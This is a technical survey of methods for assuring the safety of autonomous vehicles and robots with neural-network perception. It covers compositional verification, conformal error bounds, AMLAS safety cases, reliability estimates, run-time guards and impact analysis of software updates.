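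Many verification tools check all images that differ from a given image by a small amount in each pixel. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) object that this misses the structure of many real effects. For example, a slight camera tilt can change many pixels by a large amount. They instead calculate how the image changes geometrically with the vehicle's state, which gives the verifier a defined set of images to check. This works for effects that can be described geometrically, but fog would need a different model.

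### Neural networks in RoboChart

The specification is easier to write if the network's input is a few numbers rather than an image. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) added such networks to RoboChart as a new kind of controller block that exchanges events with ordinary state machines. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended RoboTool to check that a network's weights fit its layers and to translate the network into a formal process.

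Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances itself. In the original design, a state machine calculates a correction from the error in the tilt angle and the change in that error. The researchers replaced this state machine with a network of only two nodes. The network's outputs differ slightly from the original ones, so it cannot be an exact refinement. They therefore allow a tolerance ε. A network N conforms to a specification S if

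Approx(S, ε) ⊑ N

The symbol ⊑ means "is refined by", and Approx(S, ε) behaves like S except that each output value may vary by up to ε.

To check this, the researchers divided the range of each input into 100 intervals. The original controller's output rises steadily with its inputs, so its value within an interval lies between its values at the two ends. If the network's output throughout an interval is within ε of both end values, it is also within ε of the original output there. Using Marabou, a verification tool for neural networks, the researchers confirmed that this condition holds for ε = 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1.

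This result covers every input in the range, including inputs unlike any in the training data, so it still holds when operating conditions change. Showing that the Segway stays upright with an error of up to 8.5% of the range requires a separate proof about the vehicle. The method covers only networks used for control, and Attala and colleagues leave image recognition to future work.

Slides by Daggitt (2026) illustrate a proof about the vehicle using a car in a crosswind. They separate the system into a model of the world, the conventional software and the network. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre of the road, provided that its position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 units and the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit between observations. If a camera and a second network supply the position, somebody still has to justify the 0.25 limit. An older tool, *NNV* (2020),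 was tested on another vehicle example, a cruise control system with a neural network as its controller.

### Deriving what the network has to guarantee

Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system at the network's output. One part contains the controller and the vehicle, and the other contains the camera and the network. Let P be the safety property and A an assumption about the readings. The argument then has two premises:

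1. The controller and the vehicle satisfy P whenever the readings satisfy A.
2. The camera and the network produce readings that satisfy A.

Together, these premises imply that the whole system satisfies P. The first premise involves no images, so ordinary model checking can establish it. Engineers want A to be as weak as possible because a weaker assumption is easier for the network to satisfy.

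The requirement d > d* is stronger than necessary. In the earlier example, a car at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop, and Fun2 brakes if the reading is below 90.1 metres. The car travels 3 metres between frames. If a stationary obstacle is more than 78 metres away, the network can report any distance, because the car can still stop if it brakes at the next frame. Once the obstacle is closer, the reading must be below 90.1 metres. For an obstacle at 77 metres, a reading of 88 metres violates d > d* but is harmless, while a reading of 95 metres is dangerous. The figure of 36 violations an hour includes both kinds.

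Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption automatically:

1. Check the controller and vehicle with perfect readings, to find faults that have nothing to do with perception.
2. Allow any reading at every step, and find the sequences that lead to an unsafe state.
3. Work backwards from the unsafe states, and also mark as unsafe any state from which no reading could prevent a violation.
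4. Remove all sequences that reach a marked state. Those that remain form the weakest assumption.

They applied this to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction. The simplest model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings.

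Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing further right. Only a left turn is safe, and the controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading |
|---|---|
| Right | Pointing right |
| Right | Straight |
| Centre | Pointing right |

The network can therefore misclassify an off-centre position as central or an angled heading as straight, but not both at once, because the controller would then continue straight ahead and the aircraft would leave the taxiway. Boeing was using such conditions to help work out requirements for the network.

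The method also worked with a finer division into 101 positions, deriving an assumption with 301 states from a model with 92,709 states in 82 seconds. This assumption uses only the network's estimates, so a run-time monitor could check it, but it is stricter because the monitor does not know the aircraft's true position.

The proof of the first premise does not use images, so it holds in any lighting. Unfamiliar conditions matter for the second premise, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible to prove formally. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests, which cover only the conditions in the test data.

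### Replacing the camera with a model

To say more about the second premise, engineers can replace the camera or the network with something simpler. The simplest model treats the reading as the true distance plus an error:

d* = d + e

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) both treat perception errors in this way. A verifier then has to cover every permitted value of e rather than every possible image.

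The first of these papers uses conformal prediction to derive limits on e from data. In the basic form of this method, engineers sort the errors from, say, 999 test frames from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the limit. The error on a new frame will stay within this limit with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution of errors. This guarantee holds only if the new frame comes from the same mix of conditions as the test frames, so it does not cover fog if the test frames were all recorded in clear weather.

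A more detailed model generates the images themselves. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied an emergency braking system in which a network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle. They trained a small image generator on frames from a driving simulator. Its inputs are the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a fixed range. A verifier then calculated limits on all the images the generator could produce, the distances the network could estimate from them, and the car's resulting movements.

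The researchers divided starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. They also tested their verifier with an older greyscale generator, for which an earlier method had left 3,868 cells unresolved:

| Image generator | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
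| New, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. Most of the failures are due to the limits of the brakes, not errors by the network. The model car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so no controller could stop it in time under nearly a third of the starting conditions.

These proofs do not require errors to be independent, because they cover every sequence of images that the generator can produce, including one in which bad lighting lasts for the whole approach. However, they apply to the generator, not to a real camera. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the colour generator's images scored 0.823 against frames from the simulator. Akinwande and colleagues have no formal guarantee connecting the generator to the camera, and the proofs do not cover weather outside the generator's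 ranges.

The more accurate network was harder to verify. With ten GPU-hours for each network, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for a small network with an average error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger network with an average error of 0.17 metres. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and a safety proof that covers more cells.

### Measuring the errors and calculating the risk

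Verification that assumes the worst possible image in every frame can reject a system that rarely fails. Engineers can instead measure how often each error occurs and calculate the probability of an accident. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) do this with a separate error table for each operating condition.

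For the cruise control system, engineers could collect 400 foggy images of obstacles between 70 and 80 metres away. If the network reports more than 90.1 metres for 40 of them, the car in the model fails to brake with a probability of 0.1 at each step in that situation. Combining all such probabilities with the controller and the car's movement gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. PRISM can then calculate the probability of a collision.

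Watson and colleagues applied this to TaxiNet, for which earlier work had used a single table. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Its errors on dark images were also systematic. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network classified it as pointing left in 621 dark images and estimated both position and heading correctly in only 499.

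The researchers then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line or turn too far within 40 steps. The aircraft started centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright for all 40 steps | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
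| Dark for all 40 steps | 0.551 |
| Chosen at random at each step | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single table for all images, which treats the lighting in one frame as independent of the lighting in the next. Its result is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. If half of all runs took place in the dark and half in bright light, the average probability of failure would be about 0.29, so the single table would be roughly right on average despite these errors in individual runs.

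The conditions on a real journey may change in an order that nobody knows in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting situations with two properties. From any situation in the set, each scenario, such as 20 steps in the dark, must fail with a probability of at most ε. If it does not fail, it must end in the same set. The probability of failure over k scenarios in any order is then at most

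1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01, so the limit for ten scenarios is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the researchers used ε = 0.306, so the limit for only five scenarios is 84%.

They also tested a simulated model race car that estimates its position from laser measurements. The limit was 0.74 per track segment if the track could contain any turns, but 0.13 if it had no left turns. Designers can use such results to see where the system needs restrictions or further work. The researchers warn against taking the high probabilities literally, because the models are very simplified.

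The method covers conditions in any order, provided each has an error table, so it provides no guarantee for snow if nobody collected images in snow. It also assumes that errors are independent once the lighting and the aircraft's approximate position are known. A reflection on a wet taxiway could cause the same error in many consecutive frames, and the calculated risk would then be wrong for the same reason as in the fog example.

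*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also objects that this kind of scenario-based work does not account for the limited number of test images. For instance, a network that makes no errors on 100 images could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%.

### Designing the controller around the errors

Engineers can also use measured errors to design the controller. *Conformal Safety Shielding* describes one such method, DeepDECS, which combines network verification and measured uncertainty with automatic synthesis of a controller from a Markov model. In the cruise control system, a synthesis program could compare safety margins of 10, 20 and 30 metres in fog. For each margin, it would calculate the probabilities of a collision and of unnecessary braking, then choose the smallest margin with an acceptable collision risk. If the errors in the table were measured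 in light fog, the chosen margin might be too small in heavy fog.

This approach keeps the controller separate from the network that interprets the images. *VISION-SLS* (2026) points out that the alternative, a single system trained to turn images directly into commands, is difficult to certify.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, designed a correction for a cruise control system that also keeps the car in its lane. They start from a perception contract, which assigns to each true state of the car a set of permitted readings. The contract must meet two conditions:

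- **Conformance.** The network's reading is always in the permitted set.
- **Correctness.** The car stays safe with any reading in that set.

While driving, the car has the reading but not the true state. The researchers reverse the contract to estimate which true states could have produced the reading. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were true. If a reading of 95 metres in fog could come from any distance between 70 and 100 metres, the controller assumes 70 and brakes.

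Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always among the estimated ones. The proof also assumes that a command that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. That assumption is reasonable for braking but doubtful for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane and a car near the right edge may be equally at risk but need opposite steering commands.

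Tests of the correction in the driving simulator CARLA covered three tracks, six weather settings and three steering controllers, or 54 scenarios in all. With perfect readings, every scenario was safe. With neural networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the average time to complete those scenarios by only 2.8%.

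In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was sometimes missing from the estimated set. Another neural network, trained on 5,000 recorded examples from 20 weather settings, produced these sets. In scenarios outside the training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At 10 frames a second, that would mean about 3,200 misses an hour, so the safety proof does not apply to the system as built. Not every miss leads to an accident, and the controller makes a difference. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three steering controllers, and none with another.

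### Putting the conditions into the safety case

A contract for a learned sensor can support the safety case only if the case also states where the contract holds. For the cruise control system, that part of the argument could look like this:

```
The car keeps enough distance to stop
 +- It does so if the readings satisfy the contract        proof
 +- The readings satisfy the contract in daylight
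 |  without fog                                            tests
 +- The system operates only in daylight without fog       monitoring
```

The proof supports only the first subgoal. Evidence for the second comes from training data and tests, and methods such as AMLAS organise this evidence into an argument. The third may need a run-time monitor.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a component's guarantee must keep its assumptions about input data and model accuracy when engineers combine it with others. For probabilistic contracts, *ScenicProver* gives a rule by which guarantees of 99% and 96% combine to 95%. The rule holds even if failures are correlated, but only if both figures refer to the same driving conditions. If engineers measured the 99% for a camera in daylight and the 96% for brakes on a mix of dry and wet roads by day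 and night, they cannot claim 95% for either set of conditions. They would first have to measure one component again under the other's conditions.

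## Arguing from training data, tests and run-time monitors

When no proof covers a learned component, the safety case needs an argument based on how engineers specified, trained and tested it, and on what the system does when conditions differ from those in the tests. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such an argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a camera system that detects stop signs.

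### Following one requirement through AMLAS

Engineers carry out the six stages of AMLAS alongside development and repeat a stage when a later one exposes a problem. Each stage produces artefacts (documents, data or results) and has a GSN pattern whose placeholders refer to these artefacts by letter.

| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system and its environment, safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in this environment |
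| 2. Requirements | Requirements in machine-learning terms, results of validating them | These requirements capture the original safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Trained network, development log, internal test results | The developers built the network in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | Verification results, justification of the verification data | The network meets its requirements on data its developers did not use |
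| 6. Deployment | Log of assumptions, integration test results | The network still meets the safety requirements in the real system |

The hazard in the example is that the vehicle misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. In stage 1, engineers decide how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They also work out the vehicle's stopping distance and how many camera frames will show each sign. From this they derive requirement SR1, which is that the detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path and locate it correctly in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

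At 15 metres per second and 10 frames per second, the vehicle records about 53 frames over those 80 metres, so the detector is allowed to miss the sign in at most two of them. But if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that completely misses one sign in 20 can still score 95%, so the test has to apply the limit to each sign separately.

A companion requirement, SR2, limits false detections to less than 1% of frames. At 10 frames per second this still allows almost 360 an hour, so the software that decides when to brake must ignore isolated detections.

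In stage 2, engineers translate these requirements into measures that machine-learning developers use. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines recall (the share of signs the detector finds), precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and the accuracy of the box it draws around each sign. MLR2 requires the same score across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.

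The translation is flawed because a detector can satisfy MLR1 but violate SR1. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames, draws every box correctly and never raises a false alarm. Average precision is the area under a graph of precision against recall. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so the area is 0.90, which satisfies MLR1. Yet the detector misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as SR1 allows. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold rarely defines safe performance. Their pattern also includes a claim that the new requirements are a valid development of the old ones, which experts must support by review or simulation. Either method should expose the error, and a separate requirement for recall would correct it.

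Stage 3 turns MLR2 into a data requirement, DR5, that the images must cover every viable combination of conditions. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations before engineers remove any that cannot occur. In the example, the team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. The images also come from Germany and from a different camera. The team can remove signs that do not exist on British roads, but German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left. Somebody has to judge whether that affects the detector.

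In stage 4, the developers start from a network that an autonomous truck has used and train many candidates. They choose the one that best balances missed signs against false alarms, and record the reasons in the log.

Verification in stage 5 must be independent of development, and its images should include more difficult cases than normal driving would. One test adds increasing amounts of artificial fog. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog level exceeds 0.5. If normal fog stays below that level, the engineers can argue that MLR2 holds in fog. But 0.5 is a setting in the fog model, so they must first establish what visibility it represents on a real road.

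In the example, the vehicle's computer stores the network's weights less precisely than the developers' computers did, so in stage 6 the team repeats the verification on the vehicle's hardware. The team also plans how to detect when operating conditions fall outside the network's tested range.

Teams have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment recommender, a wildfire alert system and a pedestrian emergency braking system. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, an independent study of the braking system, counts 34 artefacts in the AMLAS process. For the sepsis system, the hardest part was defining the scope and safety requirements, which clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to do together. These studies show that teams can follow AMLAS, but not how often it exposes an unsafe component.

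### Holding the artefacts as models

Because the patterns refer to artefacts by letter, a program could fill them in much as the weaving program described earlier does. Hawkins and Habli worked on both methods. The artefacts for SR1 could form a model like this:

```
SR1 <--refines-- MLR1 <--extends-- MLR2 <--supports-- DR5
                  ^                                    ^
                  | tests                              | satisfies
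               TestRun ----------uses----------> DataSet
                  |
                  +--on--> Network --trainedOn--> DataSet
```

With these links, a program can find every test that supports SR1 and report any requirement without one. It can also enforce part of the independence rule:

```
context TestRun
inv: self.uses.images->excludesAll(self.on.trainedOn.images)
```

An image that is in both the training data and the test data violates this constraint. However, the constraint does not detect when one set contains a frame almost identical to a frame in the other, such as two frames of the same sign taken a tenth of a second apart. To prevent that, the metamodel would have to record which drive each image came from and require all images from a drive to be in the same set.

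Most steps in the argument contain something a transformation can compute and something it can't:

| Step | What a program can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to SR1 | Calculate how many frames show a sign at each speed | How many missed signs are acceptable |
| SR1 to MLR1 | Test whether a score of 0.90 guarantees 95% detection | Whether the measures capture what safety requires |
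| MLR2 to DR5 | List the combinations and count the labelled images of each | Which conditions belong on the list |
| Data to network | Check that the recorded training data meet DR5 | Whether images from other roads and cameras are similar enough |
| Network to test result | Run the tests and link the scores to the right version | Whether the test images are difficult enough |

Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* describes an integrated toolchain for model-based development of systems with learned components. It also states that test data alone are generally not enough to find every unusual case in which a safety-critical system might fail.

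### Estimating reliability in use

A test score shows how a network performs on one set of images. To estimate how often it will fail in service, engineers also need the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input during use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the probability λ that a classifier gets the next input wrong. For a finite set of inputs, it is

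λ = Σ I(x) × Op(x)

where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability that x comes next. For groups of similar inputs, engineers can multiply each group's share of use by its error rate. A stop-sign detector might have these figures:

| Weather | Share of images in use | Error rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
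| Rain | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Fog | 2% | 10% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.37% |

On a route with fog in 10% of images and clear weather in 82%, the same network's λ more than triples, to 1.16%. A test set with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy images would give 3.7%, ten times the true rate on the original route. AMLAS verification deliberately includes many difficult images, so its raw score is a poor estimate of reliability in service.

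Dong and colleagues work with much smaller groups. For each image, they estimate the proportion of slightly altered versions that the network misclassifies, then weight the results by an operational profile estimated from collected data. They count only correct answers as successes, since a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly stable but useless. They assume that each altered image keeps the original's label, because in earlier measurements of real image datasets, images of different classes lay much further apart than the small alterations such tests use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) presents an initial version of the method, which produced upper limits on λ with a stated level of confidence.

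The definition assumes that successive inputs are independent. As in the earlier fog example, λ is therefore unsuitable for calculating the chance that the detector misses the same sign in every frame.

To decide what value of λ is acceptable, the researchers first look for hazards with a hazard and operability study, in which experts use guide words such as "no" or "too much" to consider deviations. They then build a fault tree and divide the system's failure target among its components. Suppose a vehicle may overlook at most one stop sign in a million, and its map omits one sign in 1,000. If map and camera failures are independent, the camera system may miss up to one sign in 1,000. But a temporary sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map and may also look unusual in the camera image, so independence is doubtful.

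A program can do this arithmetic, but people have to set the target. Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted practice for setting one in systems with learned components, and considered average human performance a promising benchmark.

### Placing guards around a learned sensor

If the sensor is not reliable enough alone, engineers can add conventional software that detects trouble and responds. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for this design for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The argument has three main claims: the sensor has the required property, guards detect when it may leave its safe range, and recovery software brings the system back to safety. The argument must also justify the claim that these three are enough together.

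The templates describe three kinds of guard. An environment guard looks for conditions in which the sensor performs badly, for example by using a light sensor to detect darkness. A health guard looks for signs of stress in the network, such as an answer that changes when the image changes slightly. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with known limits, and could reject a stop sign that appears to jump 20 metres between frames.

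Each guard can miss errors. A network can be consistently wrong about an unfamiliar object, and because its answer remains stable, the health guard does not detect the error. A false stop sign in a plausible position would pass the behaviour guard.

Bloomfield and colleagues limit machine learning to the sensor because the guards need a higher degree of assurance, which is easier to achieve with conventional software. They also discuss networks trained to output a confidence value, which could help to detect unfamiliar conditions. But this value is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the network changes.

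Adding sensors, like taking more readings from one camera, helps much less if the errors occur together. If five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority of them is right 99.1% of the time. But if half of each sensor's errors occur in fog that makes all five wrong at once, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time. The templates therefore require an argument about common causes of failure.

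The Adelard team collected further objections at two workshops with outside experts. One was that an oversensitive guard can itself make a system unsafe. For example, a guard that stops a car on a motorway at every patch of glare would increase the risk of a rear-end collision. The team recommends analysing missed dangers and false alarms together for the whole system.

### Switching behaviour with MoDALAS

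In *MoDALAS*, Langford, Chan and colleagues use models to control this kind of switching while the system operates. Their example is a small construction-site rover that uses a neural network to detect people and objects. One branch of the rover's GSN argument rests on tests, simulation and formal analysis done before use, and the other on the results of checking a goal model at run time.

The goal model uses KAOS, a notation that breaks down a system's objectives into requirements and records obstacles to them. Each goal has a condition that a program can evaluate, such as `object_dist >= 0.8` for the distance to the nearest object. MoDALAS extracts these conditions and combines them into one logical expression. An engineer has to manually connect each variable to the corresponding data on the rover, and a wrong connection could make an unsafe state look acceptable.

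To decide whether to trust the object detector, MoDALAS uses a behaviour oracle, a second neural network that receives the same camera images. A tool called Enlil adds simulated rain, dust and lens flare to images, measures how much each condition reduces the detector's recall, and uses the results to train the oracle. During operation, the oracle predicts one of three categories:

| Predicted loss of recall | Category | Response |
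|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Little impact | Continue normally |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Slow down and keep further from objects |
| More than 10% | Compromised | Stop |

Langford and colleagues demonstrated the system in three scenarios with a rover 1.1 metres long. When a passing lorry raised dust near a worker, the oracle predicted degraded detection, and the rover slowed down and left more space, then returned to its normal settings once the dust settled. When sun glare from a windscreen blinded the cameras, the rover stopped until the glare had gone.

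The third scenario concerned goals that were too strict. The original model required a friction reading of 2 newtons and a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals, so a small deviation in either would have triggered an emergency response. The researchers replaced the yes-or-no conditions with scores from 0 to 1. The readings scored about 0.80 for friction and 0.95 for pressure. MoDALAS used the lower score, which exceeded the threshold of 0.5, and let the rover continue.

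Relaxing the goal prevents unnecessary stops caused by sensor noise, but it also weakens the requirement. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a friction reading of 1.75 newtons. If the safety argument assumed 2 newtons, the relaxed goal no longer refines it, and engineers have to show that the rover can still brake in time at 1.75 newtons.

The scenarios show that the parts of MoDALAS work together, but they do not measure how often the oracle chooses the right category. Using a learned oracle also goes against Adelard's advice to keep machine learning out of the guards. The oracle uses the same images as the detector, so an unfamiliar condition could mislead both. Enlil trains it for conditions that developers can describe and simulate, so good results with dust are not evidence that it will work in snow. Finally, the oracle predicts how a condition affects the detector's average performance,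 so in clear weather it can correctly predict "little impact" even when the detector misses a particular worker.

### Gaps in specification and evidence

Burton, a safety researcher, and several colleagues have argued that gaps like these come from the nature of autonomous systems. In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton, Habli, Lawton and three co-authors describe a semantic gap, in which the conditions that normally allow a system's intended behaviour to be specified completely are missing. For example, SR1 does not make clear whether the vehicle must obey a stop sign held by a road worker, or whether it must ignore one printed on the back of a van.

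The evidence has similar gaps. For example, MLR2 does not include snow. Adding four levels of snow would increase the number of combinations from 1,728 to 6,912 but would still leave out stickers on signs and dirt on the lens.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment so that engineers can make more rigorous statements about whether requirements are complete and consistent. A causal model of the stop-sign example might show that rain both hides the sign and lengthens the braking distance. The team would then know to test detection in heavy rain at a greater distance than on a dry road. But the model can include only causes that somebody has identified. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty is unavoidable, and want developers to keep revising their arguments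 and be open about how strong each claim is.

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues respond to such worries by arguing that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, but that engineers need to supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. This is closer to Burton's position than it may sound. Habli co-wrote *The Safety of Autonomy*, *Mind the Gaps* and the AMLAS paper, and the AMLAS team itself lists precise safety metrics, the justification of data requirements and monitoring throughout a system's life as open questions.

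Others respond by widening the argument. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so its developers recommend combining it with guidance on the whole system. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes one such combination, the BIG Argument, which adds methods for complex environments and for ethics. A wider argument helps with hazards that arise between components, but the claim about the detector still rests on the same images and tests.

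Another approach is to confine the difficulty to one part of the system, much as contracts for perception do. *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* divides assurance into showing that the system's internal model of the world is accurate and showing that its actions are safe given that model. But if the detector misses a stop sign, the world model will not contain the sign, and the vehicle can drive through the junction without violating any property engineers have proved about its actions.

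## Keeping the argument true as the system changes

After a software update, a repair or a change of route, engineers have to find out which claims in the safety case still hold. Change impact analysis helps by following traceability links from whatever changed to the claims and evidence that depend on it.

### Following links from a change

Suppose the shuttle's brake supplier releases software that raises the maximum deceleration from 4 to 5 metres per second squared. Three items of evidence in the safety case depend on the brakes in some way, but the engineers recorded links for only two of them:

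```
Brake controller specification
 +--> Stopping-time calculation --> The shuttle stops within 2 seconds
 +--> Brake-light test          --> The lights warn drivers behind

Passenger test                  --> Standing passengers keep their footing
```

A program starts at the specification, follows both links, and flags the calculation, the brake-light test and the claims above them.

| Evidence | Flagged? | Affected by the update? | Result |
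|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping-time calculation | Yes | Yes | Engineers recalculate: 1.4 seconds instead of 1.65 |
| Brake-light test | Yes | No | False alarm |
| Passenger test | No | Yes | Missed effect |

Missing an effect of a change is the more dangerous error. The testers braked at 4 metres per second squared, but the updated shuttle brakes at 5, and some standing passengers may fall. The safety case still cites the old test, and the update looks like an improvement because the shuttle now stops sooner.

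The false alarm wastes a test. It occurs because the brake-light test is linked to the whole specification, although the update changed only one number in it. Many false alarms can also harm safety, since engineers who have found nothing wrong with fifty flagged items may not look closely at the next one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites a survey by Cârlan and colleagues that found existing impact analyses overly pessimistic.

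Finer links reduce false alarms. If the brake-light test were linked only to the timing of the lights, the program would not flag it. To catch the missed effect, somebody has to realise that harder braking affects passengers and link the passenger test to the deceleration.

### Reuse, revise or recheck

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* defines three verdicts that are more precise than a flag, which only marks something for engineers to look at. "Reuse" means that the claim or evidence still holds, "revise" means that it does not, and "recheck" means that the analysis is inconclusive.

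*Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems* (Chechik, 2025), a conference keynote, applies these verdicts to a driver-assistance system. The top claim is that the driver immediately regains full control whenever the system raises an alarm. A query lists all the alarms in the system's state machine, and the argument has one goal for each. Suppose engineers remove the alarm for unknown lane markings and add one for breaking the speed limit.

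The analysis first works down from the top claim, rerunning the query and comparing the new list of alarms with the old one. The goal for the lane-marking alarm is now obsolete and the speed-limit alarm has no goal, so the strategy is marked "revise". The analysis then works up from the evidence, checking whether each remaining item still supports its goal. Each goal gets the worst verdict among its strategy and subgoals, ranked from worst to best as "revise", "recheck" and "reuse". The top claim therefore stays at "revise" until someone adds the missing goal and supports it.

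Checking old evidence can be much faster than producing it again. One method compares the structure of the old and new models, which takes time proportional to the size of the model. The time needed to repeat the model checking can grow exponentially with the complexity of the property.

The analysis works best on arguments that engineers built from formal templates. It marks any strategy written by hand, and everything below it, "recheck". It also marks evidence "reuse" if the model named in the evidence's goal has not changed. If the goal for the passenger test did not refer to the brake model, the test would be marked "reuse" after the brake update. This would be a more serious error than failing to flag the test, because the label wrongly affirms that the result still holds.

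### Over-the-air updates

Carmakers have traditionally recalled vehicles to update their software. Over-the-air updates avoid the workshop visit, but Annable and colleagues point out in their 2024 slides that a mechanic could inspect the vehicle, check whether the update had worked and restore the old software if it had not. Without a mechanic, the vehicle's own software has to do all of this. It must also check the surroundings, because a failed update could leave the driver stranded somewhere dangerous. Some of the new code comes from suppliers who may not reveal how it works.

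Updates also increase the number of software versions on the road. Chechik explains that some owners skip updates or have poor internet connections, while others install third-party apps. If owners can install any combination of ten optional updates, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions.

The McMaster group proposed to manage this with Workflow+, whose models link each safety activity to the data it uses and produces. In May 2024 some of the necessary parts existed and others did not:

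| Task | Already in the framework | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a change | Detailed links between activities and data | Finding every vehicle variant that a change affects |
| Reusing earlier work | Metamodels that serve as templates | Sharing parts of a process between versions and recording which version uses them |
| Organising data | Small units of data, for precise tracing | Grouping the data by physical component and supplier |
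| Writing the argument | Constraints that a program checks for each system | Semi-automatic generation |

Annable and colleagues call impact analysis a primary capability of the framework and consider it crucial to avoid missed effects. They expect detailed links to reduce both missed effects and false alarms, but the slides contain no counts of either. They believed an extended version of Workflow+ would solve the problems of over-the-air updates, but in 2024 this was still a plan.

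### One argument for many variants

A software product line is a family of products that share some features and differ in others. With n optional features there can be up to 2ⁿ products, too many to write a separate assurance case for each. Engineers can instead build one model of the whole family and label each part with the features it requires. They then "lift" an analysis by rewriting it to process the whole family in one run.

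If f is the ordinary analysis and f↑ the lifted one, then for every family X and every permitted combination of features c,

f↑(X)|c = f(X|c)

The notation "|c" means "keep only the part that belongs to combination c". Analysing the family and then picking out one car's result must give the same answer as analysing that car alone.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* also lifts the argument. When model checking supports a claim about a family, engineers have to establish four things:

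1. The formal property expresses the intended requirement.
2. The lifted model checker found no violation in any product.
3. The ordinary model checker detects every violation.
4. The lifted model checker agrees with the ordinary one, as in the equation above.

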